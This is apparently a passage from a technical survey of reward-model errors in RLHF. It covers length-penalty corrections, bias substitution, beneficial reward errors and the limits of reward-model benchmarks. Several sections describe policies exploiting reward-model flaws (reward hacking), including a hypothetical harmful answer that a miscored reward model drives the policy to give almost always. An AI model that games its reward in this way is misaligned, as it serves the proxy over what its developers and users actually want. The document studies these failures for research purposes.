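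Lamparth and colleagues recognize that length has no value of its own in their example of overcorrection. Their proxy already gives quality its full weight, so the extra reward for length pushes in the right direction but adds no information. Removing the reward for length loses information when that reward was partly deserved. Suppose the true reward gives length a weight of 0.6 and quality a weight of 1, the two features are uncorrelated, and the proxy gives each a weight of 1. The length error is 0.4 and the loss is 0.08. Deleting the whole length term leaves an error of −0.6 and raises the loss to 0.18. The correlation between the proxy and the true reward falls from 0.97 to 0.86, so the trained policy is also worse at the same KL divergence. This harm doesn't require a second flaw, and a smaller length penalty would fix it.

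Some cases fit both descriptions. A reward model may give too little reward for quality because it can't measure quality reliably, and too much for length, which often accompanies quality. With an error of −0.5 on quality, 0.3 on length and a correlation of 0.6, deleting the length error raises the loss from 0.08 to 0.125. The length error was useful only because the reward model had no better source of information about quality. Once developers fix the error on quality, deleting the length error helps.

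This suggests training policies with neither correction, with each correction alone and with both, and comparing them at the same KL divergence. If the length correction does harm alone but helps once the confidence error is also corrected, the errors were offsetting each other. If it does harm in both cases, the reward for length carried information. If the harm disappears when the KL divergences match, the correction had mainly changed how hard training optimized the reward.

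Lamparth and colleagues propose a test that takes less work and applies only a fraction of the correction. If some fraction beats no correction, they conclude that the full correction went too far, and if none does, that it removed useful signal. This test can't identify offsetting errors. In the length and confidence example, the confidence error causes the harm, but removing 20% of the length error helps, so the test would indicate a simple overshoot. If the length error had started at 0.8, the confidence error would still be the cause, but removing any part of the length error would do harm, so the test would indicate lost information.

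### How far the assumptions hold

When β is large, the formula for the policy's mean doesn't require Gaussian features. The approximation that Shapira and colleagues give for a single behavior extends to any feature. The feature's average changes by roughly its covariance with the reward, divided by β, which reduces to $\Sigma c/\beta$ for linear rewards. Similarly, the loss is roughly the variance of the proxy's error divided by 2β, whatever the shape of the two rewards. Both approximations fail as β falls.

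Real reward models aren't linear in length. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) observes that theoretical work usually assumes linear rewards over known features. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fitted the relation between length and score and found that scores rise in a nearly straight line for short responses, then flatten, and in some cases fall slightly for very long ones. Lamparth and colleagues place the flattening at roughly 100 tokens. A fixed penalty per word that is right for short answers will therefore penalize long ones too heavily. The length error then changes sign within one reward model, so the error affecting the policy changes as its answers get longer or shorter.

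Lamparth and colleagues also added a squared length term to their model. With a coefficient of 0.4 and β at 4, both changes become 25% larger but keep their direction. They checked such predictions by fitting reward models to 100,000 simulated comparisons, 50 times for each setting. In one setting the formula predicted a change in true reward of −0.0938, and the simulations gave −0.0935.

Curvature matters more when the developer estimates the correction from unrepresentative responses. In a version with a stronger squared term, fitting a straight line to responses of typical length gives a length coefficient of 1, and subtracting it lowers true reward by 0.10. Fitting the line to responses that average 1.5 standard deviations shorter gives a coefficient of −1.4. Subtracting this adds a reward for length, and true reward rises by 0.14. The reward model, the reference policy and β are the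 same in both cases.

The model also assumes that each error has the same coefficient everywhere. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a bound in which the reward model's error on its training data is multiplied by a factor that grows as the policy moves to responses that are rare in those data. If the reward model's training data came from the reference policy, the mean squared probability ratio on which such a factor depends would equal $e^{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ in the Gaussian model. The length correction raises the KL divergence from 0.7 to 1, which raises this mean from about 4 to about 7. The bound allows larger errors without showing that they occur, but it is a reason not to assume that the extra movement is harmless.

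The effective β often differs from the value a developer sets. Deleting a term from the reward can increase the spread of the scores, because the term may have been cancelling others. In the length and confidence example, the standard deviation of the proxy rises from 1.18 to 1.41, which is equivalent to lowering β by about 16%. This causes a little under half of the increase in the loss, and the changed balance between the features causes the rest. Many training systems also divide the scores by a running estimate of their standard deviation, which, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, multiplies the effective β by that standard deviation. In the Gaussian model, this normalization would give both policies the same KL divergence, so the comparison would show only the effect of the changed balance.

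Training may not optimize the intended objective. Computing the KL divergence over whole responses is infeasible, so developers estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared two common estimators, each placed either in the reward or in the training loss. Both estimators are right on average, but only one of the four combinations also gives the right gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model. That combination puts the simpler estimator, the log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities, in the reward. When the same estimator is in the loss, its average gradient is zero, so the penalty has no systematic effect whatever the value of β. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, puts the other estimator in the loss, which also gives a biased gradient.

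Shah and colleagues tested how much this matters by training two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on math problems. GRPO's version trained stably, but the versions with correct gradients produced better models. The reward was an automatic check of the final answer, so the experiments test the KL penalty and not the effects of a flawed reward model.

Even with a correct gradient, training usually stops well short of the optimum. Lamparth and colleagues set β to 0.02 in their training runs. If the proxy reward had a standard deviation of 1, the formula would place the policy 50 standard deviations from the reference policy, where no real response lies. Stopping early reduces the harm in the length and confidence example but doesn't remove it. If both policies move halfway to their optimum in a straight line, the loss is 0.175 without the correction and 0.25 with it. That gap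 is a quarter as large as at the optimum, so a short training run can make a harmful correction look almost neutral.

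## Reward errors that help the policy learn

When training stops early, a reward model with an error can also produce a better policy than an accurate one would. The formula for the optimal policy can't show this because it gives only the policy that training would eventually reach.

### How a policy stalls

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses policy gradient methods. The training program samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and compares each score with the policy's average. It then makes above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely. In the simplest case, the policy has one adjustable number per response, called a logit, and each probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. Without a KL penalty, the logit of response $y$ changes at the rate

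$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. The factor $\pi(y)$ appears because the policy can learn from a response only as often as it produces it.

Suppose the policy gives the best response (reward 1) with probability 5%, a mediocre one (reward 0.8) with probability 50%, and a bad one (reward −1) with probability 45%. The average reward is 0, so the best response's logit rises at a rate of 0.05 and the mediocre one's at 0.4, eight times as fast. As the mediocre response becomes more likely, the average reward approaches 0.8 and the policy changes more slowly. The best response is still better than average, but its probability has fallen to about 1%, so its logit barely rises.

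Suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1. The table compares the true reward over time with and without this error, computed by solving the equation above numerically.

| Training time | True reward, accurate scores | True reward, mediocre response scored −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 600 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

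Correcting the error helps at first, because the mediocre response is much better than the starting average, but it does harm after time 10. The policy reaches a true reward of 0.9 at about time 13 with the error and about time 530 without it. The error offsets a weakness in the training method, so this is a second-best problem even though the reward model has no other flaw.

### Which errors help

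Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort reward errors by their effect on the rise of true reward.

| Error | Effect |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy may learn to give the bad response |
| A common bad response gets a middling score | Harmful: the policy may stall on it |
| A response gets a wrong score that is below the policy's average | Usually harmless: it loses probability anyway |
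| A response that the policy almost never gives gets a wrong score | Harmless for a limited time |
| A mediocre response, more common than the best one, gets a low score | Can help: the policy doesn't stall on it |

The third entry doesn't apply to an error that gives the best response a low score. The fourth depends on how long training lasts. Shang and colleagues can guarantee that such an error is harmless only when the response's initial probability is below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with training time, so a rare exploit may still matter in a long training run.

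Their main theorem concerns the last entry. It assumes a single prompt, exact gradients, very small training steps, no KL penalty and a separate logit for each response. The prompt has one best response, one mediocre response with a positive reward, and a set of equally bad responses with rewards of zero or less. The best response must start with a very low probability $p$, and the bad ones with a combined probability that is neither too low nor too high. With accurate scores, the time to get close to the maximum true reward is at least a constant times $p^{-14/13}$. If the mediocre response instead gets the same score as the bad ones, that time is at most a constant times $p^{-1}$. As $p$ shrinks, the difference between the two times grows without limit.

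These conditions are strict. For rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, they require the bad responses to start between 4% and 8% and the best one below about one in a million. The ratio of the two bounds also grows slowly, doubling only when $p$ falls by a factor of about 8,000. But the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Shang and colleagues simulated five responses with these rewards and saw clear stalls when the best response started at 5%, and shorter ones at 10% and 15%.

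Real language models don't have a separate logit for each response, so training on one response also changes the probability of similar ones. Rewarding a half-finished proof can make the complete proof more likely, since the two may share their opening steps. Shang and colleagues prove that if the mediocre and best responses are similar enough, scoring the mediocre one low becomes harmful and can keep the policy from ever favoring the best one. If training on the mediocre response instead makes the best one less likely, the stall gets worse. So a developer can't classify an error from the scores alone.

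They also tested the idea on a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Each prompt came with two formatting rules, such as starting the response with a verb, and only a response that followed both counted as correct. One version of the reward gave half a point per rule, and the other gave one point only for following both. When the policy initially followed one rule much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier rule. The all-or-nothing reward taught both rules in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. With other pairs of rules, partial credit taught both quickly and the all-or-nothing reward failed. Removing undeserved partial credit is therefore risky when fully correct responses are rare, because the policy may hardly ever receive a reward.

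### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Ivison and colleagues found that a more accurate reward model can produce a worse policy, and so did Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*. Chen and colleagues trained three sizes of T5, an older language model, to answer factual questions. They used reward models from different stages of training, with accuracies of 64% to 77% for factuality and similar or lower ranges for relevance and completeness. The best policies came from moderately accurate reward models. Chen and colleagues suggested that highly accurate ones lead to overfitting, but their evidence doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy because the reward models also differed in how long they had trained. They also evaluated the final policies with reward models that were only 70% to 78% accurate.

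*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a more precise explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while policy gradient also depends on how far apart they are. Reward variance measures this spread across the responses that the current policy gives to a prompt. If a reward model scores all the likely responses almost equally, the policy gets almost no signal about which to prefer, even if the order is perfect.

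"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least a constant times V to the power −1/3, where V is the variance of the reward model's scores under the initial policy, averaged over prompts. Dividing V by eight doubles this minimum time. The bound holds for an increase in any reward, including the true one. The paper also constructs two reward models for a policy that has a separate logit for each response to each prompt. One ranks every pair of responses correctly but gives them nearly identical scores, so training can be arbitrarily slow. The other ranks almost every pair wrongly but scores one good response far above the rest, so training is fast. The construction works for almost any two accuracy levels, so moderate accuracy has no special advantage.

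However, low initial variance doesn't explain why the policy stalls on a mediocre response. In the three-response example, the initial reward variance is 0.82 with accurate scores and 0.19 with the error. With accurate scores, the variance falls to about 0.01 by time 100 as the policy settles on one response. A developer who checked the variance only at the start would choose the accurate scores, even though the policy learns more slowly with them.

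To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and used a strong public reward model as the true reward. They fitted five reward models to different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. They made a sixth, with perfect accuracy but low variance, by multiplying the true reward by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This preserves the order of the responses but removes nearly all the signal on those prompts. They put all the rewards on a common overall scale before training the policy.

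| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted only to the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Fitted only to the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Perfect order, low variance | 0.111 | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |

The low-variance reward model raised true reward more slowly than less accurate ones did. In the first two of six epochs (rounds of training), training on one of the fitted reward models raised true reward more than training on the true reward did. This is stronger evidence than the constructed case, since nobody had weakened the true reward to slow training.

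A second experiment used four public reward models and several policies. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with basic fine-tuning, RM-Tulu-V2-8B raised true reward the most, by 0.320. For the version that Llama's developer had already trained to follow instructions, it raised true reward the least, by 0.097, compared with 0.124 for the best reward model. A correction that helps one policy may therefore slow down another. High variance also didn't guarantee the largest rise in true reward. The reward model with the highest variance for both policies raised proxy reward the most, but it was the least accurate on their responses and raised true reward less than the best alternative did.

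### Tests as predictors

Both groups checked whether their measures predict the trained policy's quality better than ranking accuracy does. In the Pythia experiment, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the rise in true reward after one epoch. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 for accuracy on the dataset's responses. Averaging variance with accuracy gave 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues had designed to be accurate but slow for a policy to learn from, so they make accuracy look like a worse predictor than it is. In four further versions of the experiment, variance alone had correlations between 0.26 and 0.41. The combined measure had a higher correlation each time, ranging from 0.29 to 0.89.

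Shang and colleagues instead changed how accuracy counts mistakes. Their "harm-aware" accuracy ignores a wrong ranking if the worse response still scores below the policy's average, since the policy is unlikely to move toward that response. They trained four language models with each of 13 public reward models, three times per combination. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the rise in true reward better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with that rise stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Both kinds of accuracy were much worse predictors when measured on a standard benchmark instead of the training prompts.

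Ordinary and harm-aware accuracy can both fail to predict how a reward model will affect a policy. The reward model internlm2-1_8b-reward had an ordinary accuracy of 82.8% on the training prompts and a harm-aware accuracy of 85.0% for the instruction-trained 1-billion-parameter Llama. It lowered that policy's true reward by 1.945, while another reward model with the same harm-aware accuracy raised it by 0.389. An AI judge preferred the policy trained with internlm2 to the original in fewer than 1% of comparisons. Yet for OLMo, another language model of about the same size, internlm2 produced the largest rise in true reward of all 13 reward models. Neither measure can replace a training run with the policy the developer intends to use.

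### How much depends on the training budget

A helpful error mostly speeds up learning. In the three-response example, the policy trained on accurate scores has nearly caught up by time 600. In the experiments by Razin and colleagues, true reward leveled off sooner when the policy was trained on fitted reward models than when it was trained on the true reward, and it sometimes fell as the policy exploited the fitted models' errors. One reward model can therefore do better than another after one epoch but worse after six. Real training runs are often short, so the early advantage can still matter.

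A different optimizer can also shrink the benefit. Natural policy gradient rescales the updates, which for separate logits removes the factor $\pi(y)$ from the formula. The best response's logit then always rises fastest under accurate scores. In the example, the policy still reaches a true reward of 0.9 sooner with the error, but by a factor of about 4 instead of 40. Natural policy gradient is impractical for large language models because it requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. Another theoretical remedy, a bonus for varied responses, often makes little difference in language generation. Best-of-n avoids the problem because a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for it.

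Multiplying the scores raises the variance but also magnifies the sampling noise in the gradient, and it did not change the pattern in preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues. Developers can instead change which prompts they sample. For a basic form of policy gradient, *MMR1* (2025) derives a lower bound on the expected improvement per update that grows in proportion to a prompt's reward variance. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) describes a method that allocates more samples to high-variance prompts, which raises the effective variance without changing the reward. A correction that slows training under uniform sampling might slow it less under such a scheme.

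With a KL penalty, some of the difference can last. If β is 0.1 in the three-response example, the optimal policy under accurate scores gives the best response 42% of the time and the mediocre one 58%, for a true reward of 0.88. With the error, it gives the best response almost every time, and true reward is close to 1. But the KL divergence is also higher, at 3.0 instead of 1.0, so true reward minus the penalty is 0.70 with the error and 0.79 with accurate scores. Similarly, in the Pythia experiments, policies trained with accurate reward models had typically moved less far from the reference policy at a given level of true reward, so comparing policies at equal KL divergence favors accuracy more than comparing them after equal training time.

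## Why a fixed evaluation set cannot show whether a correction worked

In those experiments, a reward model that helped one policy often slowed or harmed another. Developers still tend to judge a correction by scoring the reward model before and after it on a fixed evaluation set, which contains no information about the policy they will train. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such score can separate corrections that worked from those that did harm, even if the developers know the true reward of every response in the set.

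### Six possible outcomes

Bias substitution and overcorrection, defined earlier, are part of a fuller classification. Lamparth and colleagues compare the policies trained with and without the correction. They check whether the correction changed the average true reward, and whether it changed the average of any unwanted feature it did not target.

| True reward | No other unwanted feature shifts | Another unwanted feature shifts |
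|---|---|---|
| Rises | Clean success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No visible effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

A feature counts as unwanted if it makes no difference to expected true reward once the prompt and the other listed features are fixed. Length usually does not count as unwanted, because it is partly a sign of quality. If a correction for flattery made answers longer, the extra length would not count as a side effect. The classification therefore misses some cases that a developer might call substitution.

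It also includes some cases that a developer would leave out, because it counts shifts in either direction. For example, a length penalty that happened to make answers less overconfident would go in the right-hand column.

No real experiment measures a change of exactly zero, so Lamparth and colleagues by default ignore changes smaller than the sampling error. This makes the classification depend on the number of samples. With enough of them, almost any correction would show some shift in another feature, and the left-hand column would be nearly empty. They also allow a threshold based on effect size, which avoids this dependence.

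### One evaluation set, four reference policies

The proof uses the earlier linear-Gaussian model of length, confidence and quality, with every coefficient set to 1. The correction again deletes the length term. In the evaluation set, the three features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and only the reference policy changes.

Under every reference policy, each feature has variance 1, and confidence and quality are uncorrelated. We can then use the earlier formulas to calculate the changes in confidence and true reward from the covariances of length with confidence and with quality. The table lists the four cases at β = 1.

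| Length–confidence covariance | Length–quality covariance | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Clean success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

(In the harmful substitution case, the proof allows any length–quality covariance between 0 and 0.5.)

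On the evaluation set, the correction looks like an improvement in all four cases. The proxy's correlation with the true reward rises from 0.58 to 0.71, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly rises from 70% to 75%, and its correlation with length falls from 0.58 to zero. These numbers are the same in every case because they don't depend on the reference policy. Neither does any other score calculated only from the evaluation responses, their features, their true rewards and their proxy rewards.

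The theorem therefore applies to RewardBench, a widely used benchmark of response pairs, and to RM-Bench. Adding pairs that test for flattery, or having the reward model pick the best of four responses instead of two, would not help, because both only add information about a fixed set of responses.

Checking the targeted feature is especially uninformative. If a developer estimates the length coefficient on the evaluation set and subtracts it, the coefficient on that set becomes zero by construction, but the trained policy may still favor long answers. In the harmful substitution case, longer answers tend to be both more confident and of higher quality, so the corrected policy's answers are 0.75 standard deviations longer than the reference policy's.

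A score that ignores the reference policy obviously can't depend on it. The theorem also shows that the reference policy alone can determine whether a correction succeeds or does harm. There is some evidence that this matters in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite a finding by Malik and colleagues that reward models with high benchmark scores can train poor policies when the reward model and the policy come from different model families.

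### The same outcome from different causes

In all four cases, the corrected policy has a true reward of 1. The cases differ only in the original policy's true reward, which depends on whether the reward for length had been raising or lowering quality.

The harmful substitution case is also milder than its name suggests. Confidence falls from 1.5 to 1, closer to the 0 that the true reward would produce. True reward falls because optimization is weaker. The original proxy moves the policy to a KL divergence of 2.25, and the corrected one only to 1. If the developer raises β for the original proxy until its KL divergence is also 1, its true reward is 0.83, so the correction helps at equal KL divergence. In the overcorrection case, the same adjustment reduces the harm from 0.5 to 0.06.

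The theorem does not depend on this choice of numbers. If the length–confidence covariance in the harmful case is −0.5 instead of 0.5, the correction raises confidence from 0.5 to 1, while true reward still falls from 1.25 to 1. At a KL divergence of 1, true reward falls from 1.12 to 1. Here the two errors did offset each other. If the developer had already removed the confidence error, deleting the length term would raise true reward from 1.12 to 1.41 at the same KL divergence.

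Both versions count as harmful bias substitution and give the same scores on the evaluation set, but the harm comes from a change in optimization strength in one and from an exposed error in the other. So a developer who knows how an outcome is classified still has to find its cause.

### Measuring the trained policies

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a developer can classify a correction by comparing the outputs of a policy trained before it with those of a policy trained after it. The developer measures the average true reward and the average of each other unwanted feature on both sets of outputs. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, because each class is a combination of changes in these averages. The proof then only requires showing that the averages are finite and the classes don't overlap. The comparison doesn't depend on how the developer produced the second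 policy, so it also works for corrections that change the preference data or the training loss instead of the reward.

The result assumes a measure of true reward, which developers lack. If they had one, they could decide which policy to keep from the change in true reward alone. Measuring the other features is useful mainly because real measures of quality have their own biases. When confidence rises by 0.5 and true reward falls by 0.25, a judge who gives more than half an undeserved point per unit of confidence would prefer the corrected policy. A developer who had measured the rise in confidence would at least have reason to distrust that verdict.

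The guarantee also covers only the features that the developer lists. Lamparth and colleagues recommend claiming "no substitution within the measured panel" and nothing broader. Because the classification uses averages, it can also miss changes that leave the average the same, as could happen if a policy replaced its medium-length answers with a mixture of very short and very long ones. Lamparth and colleagues consider this a minor problem for length, confidence and flattery, where the known biases mostly shift the average.

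Some existing benchmarks do use the trained policy's own outputs. AlpacaEval uses an AI judge to compare them with another model's, and Chatbot Arena collects votes from users. Both estimate overall quality, but neither shows how the other unwanted features changed.

### Evaluation sets drawn from the reference policy

The impossibility proof requires evaluation responses that differ from those of the reference policy. A developer who draws the evaluation set from the reference policy and knows β and the true rewards can estimate the true reward each of the two policies would earn, without training either. To do this, the developer averages the true rewards of the evaluation responses, weighting each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, the factor in the formula for the optimal policy, where $r$ is the proxy reward. The weights are normalized for each prompt, and the average is computed once with each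 proxy.

Lamparth and colleagues note that weighting the responses to match the trained policy is unreliable when that policy concentrates on responses the reference policy rarely gives. In the Gaussian model, the weighting divides the effective number of responses by $e^{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. A set of 1,000 responses therefore has an effective size of about 135 at a KL divergence of 1, and less than one at a KL divergence of 5.

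Even on a perfectly representative set, ranking accuracy cannot show whether a correction worked, because it ignores the scale of the scores, which affects training as much as β does.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study the problem of rare responses more generally. They measure a policy by its regret, which is how far its average true reward falls short of the best possible, scaled so that the worst policy has a regret of 1. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with low enough average error on it leads to a policy with acceptably low regret.

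Any distribution that gives every response some probability is safe if the permitted average error is small enough, but that error, as a fraction of the range of the rewards, has to be smaller than the probability of the rarest response. If that probability is one in a billion, the error must be less than a billionth of the range, and no one could train or test a reward model to that precision.

For any fixed error limit, the data distribution is unsafe if some bad policy's responses are rare enough in the data. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. The data may include many ordinary harmful answers, all with low scores, but hardly any in which a cat emoji replaces every space. A reward model could give the emoji answers high scores with almost no effect on its average error, and the policy could learn to produce them. Collecting different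 data may not help, because if the permitted error is 1% and there are more than 100 such styles of harmful answer with no responses in common, at least one of them must make up less than 1% of any dataset.

Even with a KL penalty, a test set drawn from the reference policy can miss a reward model error that the trained policy exploits. Suppose the reference policy gives one harmful answer once in a million responses, and the reward model scores it 20 points above everything else. At β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of that answer by $e^{20}$, about 485 million, and gives it more than 99% of the time. Only about two in a million pairs of the reference policy's responses would include that answer, so a test on such pairs would almost certainly miss the error.

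These worst-case results show that a reward model can pass the test and still train a bad policy, but not how often this happens in ordinary training. Fluri and colleagues expect neural networks to do better than the worst case, and leave open how many real failures their results explain. They also consider one reward model at a time instead of comparing a model before and after a correction. But their argument applies to each version, so a lower average error after the correction doesn't guarantee lower regret.

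### How well accuracy predicts the outcome in practice

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured the typical case in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. In the label-noise experiment mentioned earlier, all ten reward models were versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, fitted to about 105,000 preference pairs. Each served in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured the policy's gain in true reward from optimizing the proxy, as a fraction of its gain from optimizing the true reward directly.

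The rank correlations reported earlier, 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, are between accuracy and this fraction. Best-of-n used 1,280 responses per prompt, and the reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, ran without a KL penalty. Given these correlations, accuracy is informative on average, but reward models with similar accuracy often produced quite different policies. The most accurate reward model also often failed to produce the best policy. Under PPO, its policy's reciprocal rank averaged 0.52, about what it would be if that policy always came second.

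Drawing the evaluation responses from the model to be trained did not reliably help. The correlation rose slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, but fell for best-of-n, from 0.75 to 0.64. The quality of the responses mattered more than their source. Accuracy was most informative on pairs of very good and middling responses for PPO, and on pairs of middling and poor responses for best-of-n. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because PPO moves the policy further, so that it mostly has to choose among good responses.

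With a moderate KL penalty (β = 0.05), accuracy correlated more strongly with policy performance, at 0.67 compared with 0.48 without a penalty. But the most accurate reward model's policy ranked lower, so accuracy was less reliable for identifying the best reward model. The main experiment found a correlation of 0.61 without a penalty, so differences of this size may be partly noise.

Accuracy also failed to predict overoptimization. Heavier best-of-n selection hardly ever lowered true reward when the reward model used as the true reward was fitted to unflipped labels, but it eventually did so with nearly every proxy when that model was fitted to labels with 15% flipped, even at similar accuracy.

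The experiment probably makes accuracy look more useful for judging a correction than it is. It used randomly flipped labels, which don't favor any feature, whereas a length penalty is meant to change the balance between features. The proxies and the "true" reward also started from the same language model, so they may share errors that a comparison with human judgment would reveal.

The reward models also covered a wide range of label noise, which makes them easier to tell apart. When Wen and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead, the correlation for best-of-n was much lower, possibly because the reward models were so similar in accuracy. A developer whose correction changes accuracy by only a point or two is also comparing reward models of similar accuracy.

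## Training experiments that correct for length

The most direct test of a correction is to train one policy with it and another without it, then compare their answers. Many such experiments correct for length, and their results range from clear gains to large losses.

### The first length corrections

Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, balanced the preference data by length before fitting the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues summarize the results on three datasets. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On Stack, the correlation fell to nearly zero and accuracy fell by 8.1 points, yet simulated raters preferred the resulting policy to the uncorrected one 57% of the time. On RLCD, accuracy fell by 6.9 points, the correlation hardly changed,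 and the raters preferred the corrected policy only 44% of the time.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, so a length penalty has to go into the training loss. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) added one. In theory, this gives the same optimal policy as subtracting a fixed amount per word from the reward. On a summarization task at β = 0.05, two penalty strengths lowered the GPT-4-judged win rate from about 56% to 45% and 44%. Park and colleagues described the drop as not statistically significant. Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant, although each setting had only one training run. At other values of β and on a second dataset, the changes were within two standard errors. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*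 (2024) changed the DPO loss in a different way, which improved performance and made answers 10% to 40% shorter.

Researchers had found a related problem in computer vision, where image classifiers can learn shortcuts, features that predict the right label in the training images but not elsewhere. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), correcting classifiers for one labeled shortcut made them rely more on a second, unlabeled one than ordinary training did. The corrected classifiers still did better on images with neither shortcut. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) observes that real data contain several shortcuts, that any set of corrections covers only some of them, and that the field had no theory of when correcting one shortcut increases reliance on another.

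### A penalty that lowered factual accuracy

The clearest case of harm in a language model is the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues from the introduction. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average. They scored answers with a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, then subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens of the answer. For each penalty, they did four runs of 600 steps with different random seeds. They set β to 0.02 and cut answers off at 256 tokens during training.

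They then measured each policy's answer length on 50 new prompts and asked it 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. The policy had to give an answer and the probability that it was right, and another language model graded the answers. Each policy also answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. To measure sycophancy, they questioned the policy's answers and counted how often it abandoned a correct one. The table gives averages with 95% confidence intervals.

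| Measure | Untrained | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
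| Separation of right from wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Separation is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A separation of 0.5 would mean that confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

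The penalty shortened the answers as intended. At the higher setting, it also made the policy more confident and less accurate, and the policy's confidence became less reliable as an indicator of whether it was right. Training without a penalty left all of these measures close to the untrained model's, so the penalty caused the change. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed about the same, and sycophancy showed no significant change. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful bias substitution, with confidence replacing length. They regard the penalty of 4 as an intermediate case because its effects on accuracy and confidence were not clearly significant.

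The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain. With 1,000 questions, sampling error in a single run would be only about ±0.03, so most of the wide interval at the higher penalty comes from differences among the four runs, some of which probably lost much more accuracy than others.

### What could have caused the loss

Between no penalty and a penalty of 8, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened by 0.19. Accuracy fell by 0.15, while confidence rose by only 0.04. Stating a higher probability doesn't make an answer wrong, so something else must link the rise in confidence to the fall in accuracy. The policy could still pick the right option on MMLU, which suggests that it had not lost much knowledge. It may have learned to answer without working through the question first. It may also have declined to answer more often, though Lamparth and colleagues think this unlikely and did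 not count refusals.

The penalty may have been too large. Lamparth and colleagues chose the values 4 and 8 by hand instead of estimating how much the reward model over-rewarded length. In a separate test, they measured a correlation of only 0.13 between this reward model's scores and length among answers to the same prompt. With a standard deviation of 50 tokens in answer length within a group, a penalty of 4 would cancel the reward for length if the scores had a standard deviation of about 15 points, and a penalty of 8 would need about 30. If the scores varied less than this, the penalty would have turned a mild preference for long answers into a preference for short ones.

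At the higher penalty, the answers were shorter than the untrained model's. The penalty may have overcorrected for length, but an exact correction can also make answers too short. In the earlier calculation with length and confidence, removing exactly the length error left the answers much too short because the remaining reward for confidence still favored shorter answers.

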